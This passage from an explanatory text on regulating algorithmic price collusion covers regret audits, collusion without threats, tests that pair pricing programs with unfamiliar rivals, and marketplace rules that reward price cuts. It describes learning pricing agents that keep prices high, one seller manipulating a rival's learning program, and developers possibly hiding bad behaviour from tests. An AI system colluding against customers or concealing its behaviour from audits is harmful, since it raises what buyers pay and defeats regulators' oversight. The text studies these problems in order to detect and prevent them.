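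The calculation also ignores retaliation. A seller that avoids undercutting because its rival would respond has just as much regret as one that never learned to undercut. Requiring low regret is therefore close to the order that Turner thought no sensible manager could obey. Hartline and colleagues can propose it as a standard because learning programs that meet it already exist, and a seller can use one whatever its rivals do. The sellers that fit demand curves and end up at the monopoly price would fail the audit but pass Harrington's test.

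### Why one replacement price is not enough

A simpler measure would compare the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which this measure would miss collusion. Two sellers have costs of 10 and 20 cents, and customers value each product at up to $1. The competitive prices are about 50 and 55 cents. Seller 2 charges 66 cents. Seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at no more than 50 cents. It charges them 30 cents and everyone else 66 cents.

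Under the example's demand formula, seller 1 earns about 17.8 cents per customer. The best single price, about 52 cents, would earn 17.7 cents, so seller 1 has no regret on the simpler measure. But if it kept the low price for customers with low valuations and lowered only the 66-cent price to 60 cents, it would earn 19.1 cents. Calibrated regret includes this improvement because the auditor can replace each price separately.

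*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the simpler measure, based on the best single price, can fail even when nobody has private information. In the paper's example, one seller manipulates a rival's learning program into charging high prices much of the time, and both sellers would pass an audit that uses this measure.

### Data, costs and tolerance

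Sales records cover only the prices a seller charged. The original audit therefore requires the seller to try every price at random from time to time and to record the probability of each choice. If a seller charges 1.66 in 1% of rounds, the auditor gives each of those rounds a weight of 100 to estimate what would have happened if the seller had always charged 1.66.

The 2025 refinement no longer requires a seller to try every price. Where data are missing, the auditor assumes the highest regret that the records allow. Suppose a shop charges $2.99 but never $3.00. If raising the price never increases sales, the shop could have earned at most one cent more per sale at $3.00. A shop that tried no price between $2.00 and $3.00 would leave much more uncertainty and could fail the audit even if its prices were competitive.

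*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives a bound on the data needed. Apart from a logarithmic factor, it grows in proportion to

(k × p / (α × r))²

where k is the number of possible prices, p the highest price, α the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price, and r the regret the auditor is willing to tolerate. For 15 prices up to 1.97, with α = 0.01 and r = 0.005, this comes to about 350 billion rounds. The bound covers the worst case and leaves out a constant, so a real audit might need far less. But halving either α or r quadruples it.

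A strict tolerance is important because when sellers all price slightly above the competitive level, their profits can rise substantially while their regret stays small. If both sellers in the two-firm market charge 1.59, each earns 0.269 and could have earned 0.273 by undercutting. Their regret is below the 0.005 target, yet their profit gain is about 40%.

The audit can also miss high prices when the auditor is uncertain about the seller's costs. If the auditor knows only a range, the audit uses the cost in that range that gives the seller the lowest regret. A seller with a true cost of 1 that charges the monopoly price of 1.925 has a regret of 0.075. If the auditor accepts costs up to 1.1, the measured regret falls to about 0.050, and at costs up to 1.53 it falls to zero. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning sellers with high prices failed the audit when the auditor had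 a narrow and accurate range of costs, but passed when the range extended far above the true cost.

The proposal combines two legal approaches. Failing the audit would be illegal even without further proof of harm, but authorities would examine the market to decide which costs are reasonable. This would require much less of them than setting a price for every seller, though it brings back part of the benchmark problem.

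A regulator with the sales records can conduct the audit, and a platform or firm can use it to check its own programs. The audit evaluates one seller's results over a particular period and does not certify the program for future use. Hartline and colleagues also describe a proposal by Chassang and Ortner to attach a "pricing wrapper" to each program, which would ensure that the combination has low regret. This would be closer than the audit to a constraint on the agent itself.

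The audit also works well for the informed traders. Orders of 300 units leave profit unclaimed when two traders know the payout, but not when three do. The auditor can distinguish these cases without knowing how many traders were informed, which a minimum order size could not do. The audit would also detect agents that trade too little by mistake. But the auditor would need a reliable estimate of how larger orders would have moved the price, and random test orders could be expensive in a real market. The audit would probably miss the agents in *The Invisible Handshake* that push prices up together, because neither would gain by stopping.

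### A learner facing a rival with fixed prices

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program with almost no regret can still end up charging high prices. In the paper's basic model, two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make. A customer will pay up to $1 and buys from the cheaper seller. If prices are in whole cents, competition should bring them down to 2 cents or less.

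One seller, the learner, uses a program with almost no regret. The other chooses its price at random from a fixed distribution and never responds to the learner. Suppose the random seller is equally likely to charge any price up to $1. The learner earns the most by charging 50 cents, which wins the sale half the time and earns 25 cents per round on average. The random seller wins the other half at an average price of 25 cents, so it earns 12.5 cents per round. Customers pay 37.5 cents on average.

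The random seller can do better by choosing its distribution carefully. With 100 possible prices, its best distribution makes every price from 36 to 98 cents almost equally profitable for the learner, with a slight advantage for 98. So the learner charges 98 cents, and the random seller usually undercuts it. Each earns about 36 cents per round, and customers pay about 73 cents on average.

Neither seller makes a threat, since one of them ignores everything the other does. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the learner has vanishing calibrated regret, the random seller can draw its prices from a fixed distribution such that neither seller would gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other program. If the random seller began to undercut the learner systematically, the learner would adapt and prices would fall. High prices can therefore last without threats, even when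 both sellers maximise their long-run profit.

This is a serious objection to Harrington's ban, because both sellers would pass. It is weaker against a regret audit that covers the whole market. In the first example, once the learner has settled at 50 cents, the random seller could have earned almost four times as much by charging 49 cents every time. It therefore has high regret and would fail the audit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues confirm that prices become competitive if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret.

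The audit cannot protect customers if only some sellers have to pass it. A firm that adopts an approved program gives its rival an incentive to use a fixed strategy, and the resulting high prices benefit the approved firm too. Hartline does not count this as collusion, but he agrees that the rival needs regulating. However, a regulator may be unable to distinguish a seller that manipulates the market from one that sets prices without much thought. Hartline concludes that the rules would have to cover both, which may be hard in practice. A small shop that never changes its prices could fail for the same reason as a sophisticated manipulator.

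### Matching agents with strangers

Prices fell when researchers paired Q-learning sellers that had not trained together, which suggests another test. Before a firm deploys a pricing program, an inspector could switch off its learning, match it with programs that trained elsewhere, and see whether prices stay high.

Low prices in the test would show that the program has no general method of keeping prices high with those rivals, but not that it is safe to deploy. Two programs that collude with each other could pass when tested apart and return to high prices when reunited. Programs that have not trained together can also learn to collude if they continue learning in the market, as they did in the original experiment. A useful test would therefore have a second stage, in which the programs learn together and the inspector observes whether prices rise.

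High prices with strangers are more informative, but they have several possible causes. The program may have learned a punishment that works against many rivals, or it may charge high prices whatever its rivals do, as Frick's second group of neural-network sellers did. An inspector could distinguish these explanations by forcing the stranger to cut its price and checking how the program responds. The inspector could also use this trial to estimate the program's regret.

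The result also depends on which unfamiliar programs the inspector chooses, because programs from the same supplier may behave similarly even if they never trained together. Hartline and colleagues warn that simulated tests can cover only a small part of what a pricing program might encounter, and that real conditions may be very different. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a reason to expect some developers to hide bad behaviour from tests.

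A firm can run a basic version of the test with several programs it has trained separately. Testing against actual competitors requires access to their programs, which a regulator or shared supplier is more likely to have. The result applies to a program with a particular group of rivals, so it cannot certify the program alone. In trading, the test would probably be better at finding agents that hold back because of the learning bias than agents that rely on price triggers, because the latter might compete with unfamiliar rivals and pass.

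### Steering buyers to cheaper sellers

A marketplace can make price cuts more rewarding without judging any seller's program. In a draft of *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) tested rules that give sellers more exposure when they lower their prices. The simplest rule shows customers only a set number of the cheapest products. Customers benefit from lower prices but lose some choice.

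The rule's effect depends on whether sellers collude. The table applies the rule to the two-firm market, where the platform shows only the cheaper seller and chooses at random if prices are equal. Customers' benefit reflects both price and choice.

| Sellers' behaviour | Products shown | Price | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Competing | Both | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| Competing | Cheaper one only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
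| Colluding | Both | 1.925 | 0.33 |
| Colluding | Cheaper one only | 1.80 | 0.29 |

Competing sellers cut their prices to cost, because whichever seller charges more sells nothing. Colluding sellers can agree, or learn, to charge 1.80 and take turns being shown. Customers then pay less but are worse off overall. In theory, two firms can sustain this arrangement if their discount factor is above 1/2, and the original Q-learning sellers had a discount factor well above that.

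Johnson and colleagues therefore designed a second rule that also depends on past prices. A seller that cuts its price keeps its extra exposure in later rounds, unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. If both sellers charge 1.80, the margin is 0.10, and one seller cuts its price to 1.70, its rival has to charge less than 1.60 to take back the customers. This makes it more expensive for the rival to punish the cut and gives the first seller more time to profit from it. In theory, the rule can make collusion unsustainable even among extremely patient firms.

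In simulations with Q-learning sellers, the simple rule lowered prices, but not always by enough to make up for the loss of choice. When customers benefited, the gain sometimes exceeded 35%. The second rule lowered prices much further, and customers' gains sometimes exceeded 75%. The published article, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), likewise concludes that a platform may have to consider past behaviour and treat sellers unequally, which disrupts their ability to take turns and share the profits.

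The platform can apply either rule to the whole group using only the sellers' prices, without estimating costs or deciding who is colluding. It may earn more by doing so, depending on how it charges sellers, but it may also have reasons to prefer high prices. A rule based only on price can also hide a better product that costs more to make, because, unlike a regret audit, it cannot show that the product's higher price is competitive.

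Financial exchanges already steer orders in a similar way, since investors normally trade at the best available price. The market makers that Colliard, Foucault and Lovo simulated had this incentive to offer the best price and still stopped undercutting each other too soon. An exchange could go further and send more of the later orders to a market maker that had narrowed its spread, although nobody has shown that this would overcome the agents' learning errors. The rule has no obvious counterpart for informed traders that order too little, because they are not competing to be shown to customers.
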